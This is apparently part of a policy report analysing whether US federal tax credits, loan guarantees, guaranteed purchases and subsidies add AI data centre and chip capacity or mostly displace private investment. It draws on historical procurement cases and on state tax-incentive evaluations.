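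Unlike a guarantee, which costs the government money when a project fails, a tax credit costs money when a project goes ahead. If Congress extended the credit to data centres and all the spending planned for 2026 by the four largest spenders qualified, the credit would cost about $252 billion for that year alone, or $126 billion if half qualified. The actual cost would depend mainly on whether Congress included the chips.

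Most of that money would go to data centres that companies were already planning. Suppose they would build 10 GW in a year without the credit and 11 GW with it. At $17.5 billion per gigawatt, the government would pay $192.5 billion to get one extra gigawatt, nearly four times what it costs to build one. The credit would be cheaper than buying the extra sites outright only if it increased construction by more than 54%.

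An increase that large is unlikely while power and chips are scarce. Microsoft, for example, was already short of capacity in 2026, so a discount would not have let it open many more sites that year. Some of the credit would go to suppliers as builders bid up the price of turbines and chips. Smaller builders might respond more, since they have less money of their own. But companies normally claim an investment credit when their equipment enters service, so these builders would first have to find a lender willing to wait for the refund.

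Congress could reduce the waste by limiting the credit to spending beyond a company's previous plans, or to companies below a certain size. Reserving it for chip factories would be better still if the aim is more compute in the 2030s, because that adds to the supply of chips, the scarcest part.

### The financing that Trump's order promised

In Executive Order 14318 of July 2025, President Trump told the commerce secretary to "launch an initiative to provide financial support" for large data centres and their suppliers. He also told other agencies to report any existing support that could help.

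There is no public sign that the Commerce Department had launched this programme by early December 2026. The most thorough review of the administration's AI policy, the Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), covers the period up to 27 August. It describes the permitting and federal land work under the order but mentions no Commerce financing for data centres. It also finds no completed data centres or new power attributable to the Action Plan. The review is organised around the plan, not the order, so it could have missed a small or unpublicised programme.

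The order came with no new money, which only Congress can provide. Lawyers writing in the National Law Review in July 2025 expected officials to draw on existing programmes, such as the Energy Department's guarantees, the Export-Import Bank and the subsidies for chip factories. The Commerce Department later chose the Portsmouth gas plant for Japanese finance, but it did so under the trade deal with Japan.

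There is also no sign of a federal guarantee for a data centre itself. The Energy Department's power loans all went to energy companies, and the 2025 eligibility rules cover energy infrastructure, so a developer could more easily get a federal loan for a power plant than for chips. Two other federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, have offered to finance AI exports, including data centres abroad. The Wilson Center found no public commitment from either to a selected export package by late August. A smaller guarantee from another agency could have gone unnoticed, but one large enough to finance a gigawatt of data-centre capacity would be hard to miss.

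## Can guaranteed government purchases move the market?

A government can promise to buy what a project produces instead of lending to it. Federal orders were a major help to the makers of the first computers and microchips, who had few private customers. AI companies, by contrast, already have more demand for compute than they can meet, and there is no public sign that any federal agency has committed to buy a large amount of it before a data centre is built. A guaranteed purchase would probably help data centres less than it would help things AI companies need but hesitate to order, such as a new type of reactor.

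### How a promise to buy becomes a loan

Suppose an agency agrees to pay a developer $250 million a year for 20 years for a fixed amount of computing, whether or not the agency uses it. Running the site costs $50 million a year, which leaves $200 million for the lender and the owner. A cautious bank might want that $200 million to be at least 1.3 times the yearly loan payments, which would limit the payments to about $154 million. At 7% interest over 20 years, payments of that size would repay a loan of about $1.6 billion.

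If the developer expected the same income from customers without contracts, the bank might want $2 of income for every dollar of loan payments. It would then lend only about $1.1 billion. In this example, the agency's contract lets the developer borrow $570 million more, even before the bank offers a lower interest rate.

A guaranteed purchase works only if the contract fixes both the quantity and the price, the government has to pay even if it no longer needs the computing, and it is very unlikely to default. The government usually pays nothing if the developer never finishes the site, so it takes the risk that demand will disappear but not the risk that construction will go wrong. It takes both risks when it guarantees a loan.

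The federal government can always pay, but suppliers can't always count on it to keep buying. Its contracts normally let it cancel for its own convenience if it covers the supplier's costs so far. An agency generally can't commit money that Congress hasn't provided, and most of its multiyear contracts can last no more than five years. A bank that wants 20 years of rent may therefore prefer a private tenant with a guarantor, such as OpenAI at Portsmouth, unless Congress gives the agency special authority.

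People sometimes confuse offtake agreements with price floors and ordinary service contracts. Under a price floor, the government makes up the difference when the market price falls below a set level, but the producer still has to find its own customers. An ordinary service contract often sets only a maximum spend. An agency that signs one for "up to $200 million" may end up spending $5 million, so a bank can't lend much against the contract.

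### IBM and the air-defence computers

In the 1950s, the Air Force ordered the computers for SAGE, a system for tracking Soviet bombers. IBM built 56 of them and earned more than $500 million, according to the National Research Council's *Funding a Revolution* (1999). In its own history, IBM puts the price at $30 million per computer, which would come to about $1.7 billion, and says SAGE brought in 80% of its computing revenue between 1952 and 1955. Air Force contracts of all kinds accounted for more than half of IBM's computing revenue over the whole decade.

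The Air Force also paid to develop the computer for SAGE, so the deal was not strictly an offtake agreement. The economist Kenneth Flamm describes two closer examples, both early IBM computers, in *Military Roots*, a chapter of his history of the industry. IBM's managers saw no commercial market for computers, and its senior engineers advised against building them for a government programme. Thomas Watson Jr. changed his father's mind during the Korean War, after the company's staff surveyed federal agencies and found enough demand for about 20 machines. IBM paid for the design itself, finished the computer in under 18 months and had built 19 by 1954. It rented them for $20,000 a month, when its other machines rented for about $300.

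The second computer, the IBM 650, was a smaller machine for businesses. IBM's Washington office pledged to sell 50 to government users, which helped persuade the company to produce it, and IBM went on to sell more than a thousand. But that pledge came from IBM's own sales staff, so a believable forecast of government demand was enough without a guarantee from any agency.

The government probably brought IBM into computers sooner, but it's harder to say how much sooner the country got computers. A rival machine, the UNIVAC, was already attracting business customers when IBM delivered its first computers, though the UNIVAC's makers had relied on federal orders too. The National Research Council estimates that the government funded roughly three-quarters of the computer field in the 1950s, so there was little privately funded industry to compare with.

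SAGE did little for air defence. The full system cost $8 billion to $12 billion and was out of date by the time the Air Force finished installing it in 1963, because the main threat had shifted from bombers to missiles. The benefits went to computing instead. IBM used what it had learned in an airline reservation system, and the type of memory developed for the project became standard in computers and remained so until the 1970s.

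### Microchips for missiles and the Moon

The economist John Tilton estimated that the federal government bought every integrated circuit sold in the United States in 1962. An integrated circuit puts many electronic components on one chip. Private customers had little reason to buy them, since many cost more than $100 each, according to Electronics World (1965). NASA wanted small, light circuits for the Apollo guidance computer, and the Air Force wanted them for its Minuteman II missile.

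| Year | Total sales | Sales to the federal government | Federal share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1962 | $4m | $4m | 100% |
| 1964 | $41m | $35m | 85% |
| 1966 | $148m | $78m | 53% |
| 1968 | $312m | $115m | 37% |

Federal purchases kept growing while the federal share fell, which is consistent with early government orders having created a private market. The exact shares are uncertain. Electronics World put the military share of sales at about 65% in 1964, but it averaged company figures and may have counted differently.

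Prices fell fast. The laboratory designing the Apollo computer paid the manufacturer Fairchild $43.50 each for its first 100 circuits in February 1962, and $29.10 each for another 200 in April, according to EEJournal. By 1965 industrial customers could buy some circuits for a dollar. Larger orders gave manufacturers practice, so they threw away fewer faulty chips.

The Apollo orders were small. According to the Computer History Museum's *1962*, the guidance computer used 200,000 integrated circuits at $20 to $30 each, or $4 million to $6 million in total, and was the largest single user until Minuteman overtook it in 1965. In *Integrated circuits in military equipment*, Robert Noyce, who ran Fairchild's semiconductor business, estimated that $2 million of initial government spending had grown into about $100 million of research and development, much of it paid for by companies that expected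 a military market. Noyce was selling to that market, so he had an interest in praising it. But Fairchild and Texas Instruments had invented the integrated circuit with little direct government support, which fits his view that the orders mattered more than the research grants.

The Pentagon later tried to steer the same industry, with much less success. By 1979 military and space customers bought only about 10% of American semiconductors, and manufacturers designed their chips for other customers. The Pentagon started a programme to develop very fast military chips, and Intel refused to take part. The programme produced working chips, but by 1988 only one aircraft, the F-111D, was getting circuit boards that used them. Managers of other weapons programmes didn't want to risk their budgets on new chips that still cost more than the old ones.

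### Cargo flights to the space station

NASA used two kinds of contract to get private companies to carry cargo to the International Space Station. From 2006 it paid them fixed sums as they reached development milestones. In December 2008 it also committed to buy 12 delivery flights from SpaceX for $1.6 billion. SpaceX badly needed that commitment because it was close to running out of money. The company began regular deliveries in October 2012.

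NASA was the only customer for this service, but SpaceX could also use the Falcon 9 rocket to launch commercial satellites, so it had a reason to invest its own money. Edgar Zapata, a NASA analyst, writes in *The Opportunity in Commercial Approaches for Future NASA Deep Space Exploration Elements* that NASA's share of the rocket's development came to a few hundred million dollars.

NASA's *Falcon 9 Launch Vehicle NAFCOM Cost Estimates* (2011) compared this approach with traditional contracting, in which the agency supervises closely and pays the contractor's costs plus a fee. NASA first estimated that Falcon 9 would have cost $3.98 billion under its traditional approach and $1.7 billion under a more commercial one. After visiting SpaceX and correcting the information they had used, NASA staff revised the estimates to $1.38 billion for a traditional contract and $443 million for a fixed-price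 one.

In the corrected figures, the traditional estimate is still three times the fixed-price one, but this overstates the saving. NASA included the contractor's fee, programme support and a reserve for unexpected costs only in the traditional estimate. Together they come to $483 million, slightly more than half of the difference. The comparison also covers only cost, so it can't show that the purchase commitment got the rocket built sooner.

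A later study in the *Journal of Spacecraft and Rockets* was less favourable, finding that NASA's commercial partnerships weren't necessarily more cost-effective than its own projects, according to Gizmodo's *This New Report Shows Why NASA’s Dependence on Companies Like SpaceX*. NASA picked Rocketplane Kistler alongside SpaceX in 2006, but ended Kistler's agreement a year later because the company couldn't raise enough private money.

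### Vaccines ordered before anyone knew they worked

In July 2020 the American government agreed to buy 100 million doses of Pfizer's Covid vaccine for $1.95 billion. It would pay only if regulators authorised the vaccine and Pfizer delivered it. The order was part of Operation Warp Speed, the federal programme to develop, make and distribute Covid vaccines. In August the government ordered the same number of doses from Moderna for about $1.5 billion, and it also paid for much of the Moderna vaccine's development.

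Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, less than a year after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence. Production was slower. By the end of January 2021, the two companies had released about 64 million of the 200 million doses they were due to supply by the end of March.

The purchases probably mattered more for manufacturing than for invention. Pfizer had taken no federal money for research and would very likely have developed its vaccine without an American order, because other governments wanted it too. But a company doesn't normally make tens of millions of doses of a medicine that regulators may reject. Federal support let Moderna and others start production early, and the months this saved were worth far more to the country than any doses it might have had to throw away.

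The government also spread its risk across six vaccines. Two were never authorised in the United States, and another arrived only in 2022. Judging the programme by Pfizer and Moderna alone makes advance purchases look safer than they are.

### An order that produced nothing

In November 2004 the health department ordered 75 million doses of a new anthrax vaccine from VaxGen, a small Californian company, for $877.5 million. Congress had created a fund for such purchases because there was no private market for defences against biological attack. The department cancelled the contract in December 2006 without having received any doses.

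Under the contract, VaxGen would get most of its money only when it delivered the vaccine, but first it had to solve expensive manufacturing problems. The vaccine wasn't stable enough in storage, so regulators held up a clinical trial, and VaxGen then missed the deadline for starting it. Congress's auditors later concluded that officials had awarded the contract too early in the vaccine's development and that VaxGen had taken unrealistic risks by accepting the terms. They also found that the company hadn't known at the start exactly what data regulators would require.

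A large order is useful to a company that knows how to make the product and needs a reason to make more of it. VaxGen didn't yet have a product. NASA's milestone payments and the development money Moderna received addressed that problem by helping to pay for the work before delivery.

### Why the successful orders worked

| Purchase | Government's share of demand | Main sum | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
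| SAGE computers, 1950s | Sole buyer of the system | Over $500m to IBM | 56 computers, and commercial products later |
| Integrated circuits, 1962–68 | 100%, falling to 37% | $4m a year, rising to $115m | Private buyers in the majority by 1967 |
| Space station cargo, 2008 | Sole buyer of the service | $1.6bn to SpaceX | Regular deliveries from 2012 |
| Covid vaccines, 2020 | Sole American buyer at first | $1.95bn for Pfizer's first order | Two vaccines authorised that December |
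| Anthrax vaccine, 2004 | Nearly all | $877.5m | Cancelled, with no doses delivered |

In every successful case, the government wanted something for its own use that no private customer would yet buy in quantity. The Air Force needed computers to track bombers whether or not airlines ever bought any, so its officers had good reason to insist that the computers worked. An agency that buys computing mainly to encourage data centre construction has less reason to care whether the computing is useful.

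The National Research Council similarly found that successful federal programmes in computing research complemented private investment, usually where results were too far off or too widely shared for one company to profit from them.

Four successes and one failure don't show that guaranteed purchases usually work. People remember SAGE and Apollo because large industries followed, while few remember VaxGen. A fair test would take every large purchase commitment from a given period and count how many led to a working product and other buyers.

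### A recent model: MP Materials

In July 2025 the Defense Department made a deal with MP Materials, which owns the only large rare-earth mine in the United States. Rare earths go into the strong magnets used in missiles, drones and electric motors, and China makes most of the world's supply. The department combined several kinds of support:

- it bought $400 million of preferred shares, which could make it the largest shareholder;
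- it guaranteed a minimum price of $110 per kilogram for the company's main product, neodymium-praseodymium, for ten years;
- it promised that a new magnet factory would have buyers for everything it made for ten years, at prices that would earn at least $140 million a year before interest, tax and depreciation;
- it agreed to lend $150 million for equipment to separate other rare earths.

At the time, neodymium-praseodymium sold for about half the guaranteed price. At $60 per kilogram, the department would owe the company $50 million for every 1,000 tonnes, without receiving any of the material. The offtake part of the deal is the promise to find buyers for the magnets. It attracted private finance, as such promises are meant to, with JPMorgan and Goldman Sachs agreeing to provide $1 billion for the factory. Apple announced a $500 million order from MP Materials a few days later, but those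 magnets would come from a different factory, and the companies must have started negotiating before the Pentagon's announcement.

The factory isn't due to start up until 2028, so nobody can yet say whether the deal worked. The guarantee also gives the company less reason to cut its costs. But the department had identified a real gap in the market. Private buyers preferred cheap Chinese magnets, and an investor in an American factory had to worry that Chinese producers would cut prices and drive it out of business.

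Owners of AI data centres don't have this problem, because they can sell computing at high prices as soon as their chips are running. A price floor would so cost the government nothing and change nothing until demand collapsed, when it would become a backstop.

### What the government buys from AI companies

President Trump's July 2025 order on data centres mentions offtake agreements, but the text in the Federal Register doesn't commit any agency to buying anything.

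The closest thing to an advance purchase is a set of supercomputers at the Energy Department's laboratories. In October 2025, the department announced partnerships with Nvidia, Oracle and AMD to build them, including a machine with 100,000 Nvidia chips at Argonne National Laboratory. In the AMD partnership, the companies supply the machines and much of the money, the laboratory provides the site, and both sides share the computing. That arrangement is almost the reverse of an offtake agreement, because the companies are helping to pay for a government facility.

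Most federal spending on AI goes through ordinary service contracts. The Defense Department signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with OpenAI in June 2025 and with Anthropic, Google and xAI in July. In August, OpenAI and Anthropic offered their chatbots to civilian agencies for $1 for the first year. At that price they were subsidising the government, presumably in the hope of winning paying customers later.

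Even if the Pentagon spent the full $400 million on OpenAI and Anthropic in one year, that would be about 1% of their combined revenue, which was running at $38 billion a year by March 2026. Nobody publishes a reliable total for federal spending on AI services, because agencies buy much of it as part of larger cloud and software contracts. But if federal spending were ten times that $400 million, it would still be about a tenth of the two companies' revenue at that time, and their revenue has grown a lot since. The Pentagon had a similar share of the chip market in the 1980s, and it couldn't get chipmakers to follow its plans.

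The government could buy much more computing. A gigawatt would cost $8.5 billion to $13 billion a year, roughly a tenth of the government's annual spending on all information technology. But the largest companies were already trying to build many times that much capacity in 2026. A federal order for one more gigawatt would mostly have let the government get computing before another buyer did.

A guaranteed government order also wouldn't make chips much cheaper. In the 1970s, the price of one common type of memory chip fell by about a third each time the industry's total output doubled. If AI chips followed the same pattern, an order that added 1% to total output would lower the price by about half a percent. In 1962, by contrast, federal agencies bought all the chips sold.

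Guaranteed government purchases would matter more if private demand collapsed. An agency that had already agreed to buy a gigawatt of computing capacity for ten years would keep at least one site open and might persuade lenders to fund the completion of others. But it would also be paying boom prices for computing that had since become much cheaper.

### Where a federal order could still be decisive

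Classified computing is the clearest example of a product only a government will buy. A bank or a hospital doesn't need a data centre that can hold top-secret material, and the extra guards, shielding and vetted staff cost money. But companies may build such data centres even without a guaranteed purchase. Amazon announced in November 2025 that it would spend up to $50 billion on nearly 1.3 GW of AI and other high-performance computing for federal agencies, with construction starting in 2026. Like IBM with its early computers, Amazon seems to expect government demand and is prepared to invest before it has firm orders for all the capacity.

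A long federal contract could also require AI companies to guard their models more closely than other customers demand, though the extra security would probably make the data centres slower to build.

Government purchases are more likely to save time if they are for new power sources. When NuScale's customers in Utah refused to buy more of its output at a higher price, a federal agency could have bought the rest. If power from a first-of-a-kind reactor cost $30 per megawatt-hour more than other electricity, the extra cost for a gigawatt running all year would be about $260 million. A technology company could easily pay that, since it is only 3% of the cost of owning and running the computing equipment the reactor would supply. But the company may not want to order five reactors of an unproven design, wait ten years and let its competitors benefit from what the builder learns. A federal order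 for several identical reactors would deal with that reluctance, but it would also need to include milestone payments, or the builder could fail to deliver, as VaxGen did.

The other candidate for guaranteed purchases is chips made in the United States. In July 2025 Intel warned investors that it might pause or abandon 14A, its next advanced manufacturing process, if it couldn't find a major outside customer. The following month the government agreed to take a stake of about 10% in Intel for $8.9 billion. Owning shares gave officials a reason to help Intel find customers, but it didn't oblige anyone to buy its chips.

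The Pentagon buys too few chips to fill an advanced factory by itself. It could have more effect by promising to pay the extra cost when AI companies buy American-made chips, up to a fixed number of chips a year. Companies such as Nvidia or Microsoft would decide whether the chips were good enough, and the government would pay only when they bought them. But such a promise, like a loan guarantee for a chip factory, would do little to increase the supply of AI chips before the end of the decade.

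## Does public money draw in private investment or displace it?

Public money is most likely to attract private investment to things that banks won't yet finance, such as a prototype or an unproven kind of factory. It is less likely to do so for AI data centres at the moment. Their builders already compete for turbines, transformers and chips that manufacturers can't quickly make more of, so helping one builder mostly takes equipment from another. Virginia's auditors once credited a tax break with up to 90% of the activity at the data centres that used it, but that figure measures the tax break's effect on which state gets a data centre, not on how many the country builds.

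### How public money attracts private money

A government can share the risk with private lenders. Suppose a bank won't lend $1 billion to a project, but will lend $500 million if the government lends the rest and takes the first losses. The bank would probably have lent its $500 million to someone else otherwise, even though it looks like private money that the government attracted. If that other borrower would have built houses, the country gains compute. If it would have built a different data centre, the government may only have changed which company got the loan.

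A government can also vouch for a project. The Energy Department's engineers study a technology before the department lends, and a bank may rely on their judgement. This helps only if officials know more than the bank does. They might know more about a new reactor design, but probably not about a data centre of Nvidia servers.

Finally, a government can supply something that many companies need but none would pay for alone. Public spending helped make Northern Virginia the world's largest data centre market, although nobody planned it. *Data Center and Manufacturing Incentives* (2019), by Virginia's legislative auditors, JLARC, traces the market to firms that settled near what is now Dulles Airport in the 1940s and 1950s to work for government agencies and laboratories. An internet exchange point, where networks connect to each other, opened nearby in the 1990s, and telecoms companies followed.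 By 2024 the region had 13% of the world's reported data centre capacity, according to JLARC's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2024). This is a good example of public money drawing in private investment, but it took about half a century.

### How public money displaces private money

The most obvious waste is paying for something a company was about to build anyway, which adds no compute.

Government borrowing can also push up interest rates for everyone else, but this matters little for AI. The Congressional Budget Office's rule of thumb is that rates rise by about 0.02 percentage points when federal debt grows by 1% of national income, or a little over $300 billion. On a $14 billion data centre loan, that rise would add about $3 million a year in interest.

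Scarce equipment matters much more. If factories can't increase their output, public money only helps some buyers outbid others.

### What a subsidy does when equipment is scarce

Economists describe how strongly buyers and sellers respond to prices with two numbers. The elasticity of supply, ES, is the percentage by which sellers increase output when the price they receive rises by 1%. The elasticity of demand, ED, is the percentage by which buyers increase their purchases when the price they pay falls by 1%. If a small subsidy covers a share s of the cost for every buyer, then approximately:

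increase in output = s × ES × ED ÷ (ES + ED)

The formula comes from matching the extra amount buyers want with the extra amount sellers make. Suppose the subsidy is 10% and sellers respond by raising their price by p. Buyers then pay about (10% − p) less, so they want ED × (10% − p) more. Sellers make ES × p more. Setting these equal gives p = 10% × ED ÷ (ES + ED), and multiplying p by ES gives the increase in output.

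The table uses a 10% subsidy and an ED of 1.5. The cost estimate assumes that companies would have built 10 GW without the subsidy and that the government pays $5 billion per gigawatt, a tenth of its cost.

| How easily suppliers can expand | Increase in output | Increase in price | Public cost per extra gigawatt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all (ES = 0) | 0% | 10% | No extra capacity |
| With difficulty (ES = 0.3) | 2.5% | 8.3% | $205bn |
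| Fairly easily (ES = 2) | 8.6% | 4.3% | $63bn |
| Without limit | 15% | 0% | $38bn |

When the elasticity of supply (ES) is 0.3, suppliers capture more than four-fifths of the subsidy through higher prices. Even if the elasticity of demand (ED) were infinite, output would rise by only 3%.

A loan guarantee for one company has a different effect from a subsidy for every buyer. Suppose a guarantee lets CoreWeave order equipment for a gigawatt that it couldn't otherwise afford. The order pushes up prices, so other builders buy less and suppliers produce a little more. The share of CoreWeave's order that adds to the total is ES ÷ (ES + ED), where ES and ED are the price elasticities of supply and demand. That share is 17% if ES is 0.3 and 57% if ES is 2. At 17%, CoreWeave gains 1,000 MW, its rivals lose about 830 MW and the country gains about 170 MW.

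When equipment is scarce, helping its suppliers works much better than helping data centres. If public money lets factories produce equipment for one more gigawatt, prices fall and other suppliers cut back slightly. Total supply then rises by ED ÷ (ES + ED) of a gigawatt, or 0.83 gigawatts when ES is 0.3. Scarcity is therefore a reason to spend public money on transformer factories instead of data centres, as long as the factories wouldn't have expanded anyway.

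These calculations assume that many sellers compete. A dominant seller like Nvidia sets its own price and might respond differently. *The Economics of AI Foundation Models* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses a theoretical market in which an AI developer sells access to its model to a company that builds an application on it. In some cases, a small subsidy for using the model leads the developer to raise its fee by more than the subsidy, so the customer pays more than before and invests less in adapting the model. This happens when the developer had been keeping its fee low to stop the customer from switching later, so the result may not apply to chips.

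Qian, Mehra and Liu (2025), in *The Economics of AI Supply Chain Regulation*, analysed subsidies for the compute that companies use to adapt AI models. In their model, these subsidies benefit consumers only when computing or data preparation is already fairly cheap. Several Chinese cities offer such subsidies. Beijing's is worth 100 million yuan (about $14 million) a year, enough for less than 2 MW of AI computing at Epoch AI's estimate of yearly costs.

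### Which case is closer today

For the next year or two, an elasticity of supply (ES) of 0.3 is much closer to the truth than 2. Both values are illustrative, not measured, but long waits and sold-out production support the lower one. GE Vernova had reportedly sold out of gas turbines beyond 2030. The consultancy Wood Mackenzie put the average wait for a large power transformer at 128 weeks in the second quarter of 2025. SK Hynix, a leading maker of the memory used in AI chips, said in October 2025 that it had sold its whole output for 2026. A buyer who offers 10% more for a turbine today may move up the queue, but the factory can't make many more this year.

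Supply becomes more elastic as manufacturers build new factories. They will build only if they expect high prices to outlast construction, and turbine makers have reason to worry that AI demand will fall before a new factory is finished. A subsidy that Congress might cancel in two years won't reassure them much.

There is some evidence that electricity supply used to be quite elastic. *Have Data Centers Raised Your Electric Bill?* (2026) estimates that data centres slightly lowered average American electricity rates between 2015 and 2024. The average household lived in a state where capacity grew by 160% between 2019 and 2024, which lowered the household's rates by about 6%. Economies of scale explain the fall, since a utility with more customers can spread the cost of its plants and lines more widely.

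This doesn't show that utilities can expand as easily now. The data end in 2024, before the largest AI campuses opened, and the paper warns that supply constraints could reverse the effect. Regulators also set retail rates largely to cover a utility's average costs, which can fall even when the next power plant is expensive and slow to build.

In Virginia, for example, JLARC found that demand for power barely grew from 2006 to 2020 but would double within ten years if nothing held data centres back. Supplying even half the power those data centres would want would be difficult. If the state ignored its clean-energy law, it would need a large new gas plant every two years for 15 years, a pace that would match the busiest period of the previous decade.

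### How many data centres a tax break attracts

Researchers measure additionality with a "but for" percentage, the share of supported projects that would not have happened without the help. Bartik (2018), in *'But For' Percentages for Economic Development Incentives*, reviewed 34 estimates from 30 American studies of state and local tax breaks and grants. He concluded that a typical incentive changes the decisions of 2% to 25% of the firms that receive it, and that many of the studies probably overestimate the effect.

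Virginia's 90% figure also comes from Bartik's work. JLARC calculated that the state's sales-tax exemption was worth 21% of a data centre's operating costs over 20 years, far more than a typical incentive. On Bartik's scale, an incentive that large could account for up to 90% of the activity at the data centres that used it. JLARC warned that this calculation ignored reasons other than cost for choosing a site, such as Northern Virginia's internet connections. The data centre representatives it interviewed said the exemption had decided the choice between sites with similar costs, but their companies benefited from the exemption.

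Other officials then used the figure with less caution. Researchers in Georgia borrowed it for a 2022 evaluation because they had almost no data of their own. The Virginia Department of Taxation's *Biennial Data Center Retail Sales and Use Tax Exemption Report* (January 2026) still used it, along with the revenue expected from two years of investment, to conclude that Virginia and its localities would have been nearly $1.3 billion worse off without the exemption.

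That conclusion depends almost entirely on attributing 90% of the investment to the exemption. With the 50.2% that the legislative auditors adopted in November 2026, the same calculation gives a loss of about $2.2 billion. The exemption pays for itself only if the share is above about 75%.

Justice and Shepherd (2025), in *Tax Incentive Evaluation*, replaced Georgia's borrowed figure with their own estimate. They built a statistical model from state records on 34 data centres that had used or applied for the exemption, and from a commercial database of data centres nationwide. After allowing for competing tax breaks in neighbouring states, they attributed 30% of data centre construction in Georgia to the exemption. The state gave up $474.2 million in tax in the 2025 fiscal year, according to the Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Tax Incentive Evaluation* (2025). If the 30% applies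 equally to large and small sites, about $330 million of that went to data centres that would have come anyway.

Justice and Shepherd (2025) used a similar method for Minnesota in *Tax Expenditure Evaluation*. They estimated that the share due to the exemption fell from 50% in 2013 to 24% in 2024, as neighbouring states introduced tax breaks of their own or made existing ones easier to get. This pattern makes sense if the exemptions mainly shift data centres between states, because a state would lose its advantage once most others offered a tax break too.

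The Georgia and Minnesota estimates are more credible than the 90% figure because they use data on where companies actually built. But a state may introduce an exemption because it already expects the industry to grow, and that growth could then be mistaken for an effect of the exemption. Justice and Shepherd acknowledge that no model can include everything that affects a company's choice.

### Moving a data centre or adding one

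In 2009 Virginia and North Carolina competed for an Apple data centre. When Apple seemed to prefer Virginia, North Carolina quickly passed a tax break that would save the company an estimated $300 million over three decades, according to Justice and Shepherd. Apple chose North Carolina, and Virginia responded by broadening its own tax exemption. If the tax break changed Apple's choice, North Carolina gained a data centre because of it, but the national total didn't rise, because Apple was going to build one data centre either way.

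The formula gives a rough estimate of how much these exemptions add to national capacity. In the 2025 fiscal year, Virginia's data centre operators reported $48.6 billion of investment and $1.94 billion in tax savings, or about 4% of the cost. If every state offered the same discount, with an ED of 1.5, national capacity would rise by 1% when ES is 0.3 and by 3.4% when ES is 2. Georgia's 30% and a national increase of 1% could both be right, because Georgia's figure is the effect of one state's tax break given what its neighbours offer, while the national figure is the effect of every state offering one.

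Bloomberg Tax's *State Tax Incentives for Data Centers in Flux as Concerns Merge* (June 2026) reported that 38 states offered incentives for data centres and that about two dozen of them were considering cutbacks. If many states do cut back, researchers will be able to test the idea that the incentives mainly move data centres from one state to another. Construction should then shift towards the states that keep their incentives, and the national total should hardly change. A large fall in the national total would suggest that the tax breaks had been adding data centres.

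Federal help can likewise change which country a data centre is built in. A loan that brings a site to Ohio instead of Abu Dhabi won't bring advanced AI sooner if the company would otherwise have used the same chips in Abu Dhabi from the same date.

### Start-ups and risky loans

The most convincing evidence that public money draws in private investment comes from grants to small firms. In *Financing Innovation* (2017), the economist Sabrina Howell studied an Energy Department programme in which officials ranked applicants. She compared firms just above the cut-off for a grant with firms just below it, which should have been almost equally promising. An early grant of about $150,000 roughly doubled a firm's chance of later raising venture capital, from 10% to 19%, and increased its patents and revenue. A later grant of about $1 million had no such effect on funding.

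Howell found that firms used the early grants to build and test prototypes, which gave investors something to judge. She found little sign that winning a grant in itself persuaded investors that a firm was good. The grants helped most when firms had the most trouble raising money. Her method measures only the effect on the firms that received grants. Their venture capital might otherwise have gone to other start-ups, so the total gain in private investment was probably smaller.

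Her finding should apply to a start-up testing a new chip design or a way of cooling servers. It probably doesn't apply to Microsoft, which can pay for its own prototypes, or to most data centre builders, whose lenders already know the technology works. CoreWeave has trouble borrowing cheaply, but a prototype wouldn't reassure a lender who worries that demand for AI will fall.

The Energy Department's loans are closer in size to what a data centre needs. In September 2009 it guaranteed a $535 million loan to Solyndra, a solar panel maker, which went bankrupt two years later. In January 2010 it lent $465 million to Tesla, which repaid the loan in 2013, nine years early. In 2015 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, reported on the department's whole portfolio of about $28 billion in loans and guarantees. The department expected the portfolio to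 cost taxpayers $2.21 billion over its lifetime, including $807 million from loans that had already defaulted.

An expected loss of 8% is modest for a programme meant to take risks, but it doesn't show how many factories or power plants would not have been built without the loans. Tesla was close to running out of money in late 2008, so the loan may well have brought its first large factory forward. But Daimler had invested in Tesla before the loan closed, and stock market investors put in more money six months afterwards. Solyndra also attracted roughly $1 billion of private investment, most of which was lost. So a large private investment alongside a public loan doesn't prove that the loan was useful.

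The Energy Department's 2025 and 2026 power loans have mostly gone to established utilities, which are safer borrowers than young companies such as Tesla and Solyndra were. Losses will probably be lower, but a smaller share of the projects is likely to have needed the money.

### Subsidies for chip factories

Subsidies for chip factories can add to the supply of chips, but they can also merely change where factories are built. Virginia paid $93.4 million in grants to two memory-chip makers, Micron and Qimonda, hoping a chip industry would grow around them. JLARC found that no such industry developed. American chip manufacturing either moved overseas or stayed concentrated in a few states.

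The CHIPS Act's effect on private investment is harder to judge. TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes Nvidia's most advanced chips, announced its first Arizona factory in May 2020, more than two years before Congress passed the Act. It may have been counting on a subsidy, so the early announcement doesn't prove it would have built the factory without one. TSMC later received a grant of up to $6.6 billion and increased its planned investment to $65 billion. In March 2025 it promised another $100 billion without a new grant, while President Trump was threatening tariffs on imported chips.

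TSMC could have built much of its Arizona capacity in Taiwan, probably faster and at lower cost. The Arizona factory took more than four years from announcement to production. If the alternative was a similar factory in Taiwan, the subsidy made the chip supply less vulnerable to war or blockade but may have added nothing to the world's output.

A subsidised factory could still increase world output indirectly, if chipmakers learn from experience and others learn from them. *Industrial Policy in the Global Semiconductor Sector* (2024), by Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, estimates how much chipmakers' costs fall as they produce more. It finds that chipmakers do learn from experience, but less than people commonly believe, and that much of the benefit crosses borders, partly because chip designers work with manufacturers in several countries and take knowledge from one to another. These preliminary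 estimates suggest that a subsidy in Arizona could make chips slightly cheaper in Taiwan too. That would increase the total supply of chips for AI, but only years after the government had paid the subsidy.

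## How much computing capacity can be credited to government help?

Federal help for private AI data centres will probably have added about 0.3 gigawatt-years of computing capacity in the United States by the end of 2028, and about 1 gigawatt-year by the end of 2030. A gigawatt-year is one gigawatt of capacity available for one year, so the 2028 figure is equivalent to a one-gigawatt campus opening three to four months early. There is no known official estimate. These figures come from a simple calculation with very uncertain inputs, and the true numbers could be several times higher or close to zero.

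### How much capacity there is

Epoch AI counted 15.1 GW of server power at 96 AI data centres worldwide in late November 2026, or 19.6 GW with cooling and other overheads. The largest was Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, with 1,037 MW. Epoch AI gives no separate total for the United States, but an older Epoch AI study, quoted by Human Progress, put the American share of AI supercomputer capacity at about 75%. At that share, about 11 GW of the 15.1 GW would be in the United States.

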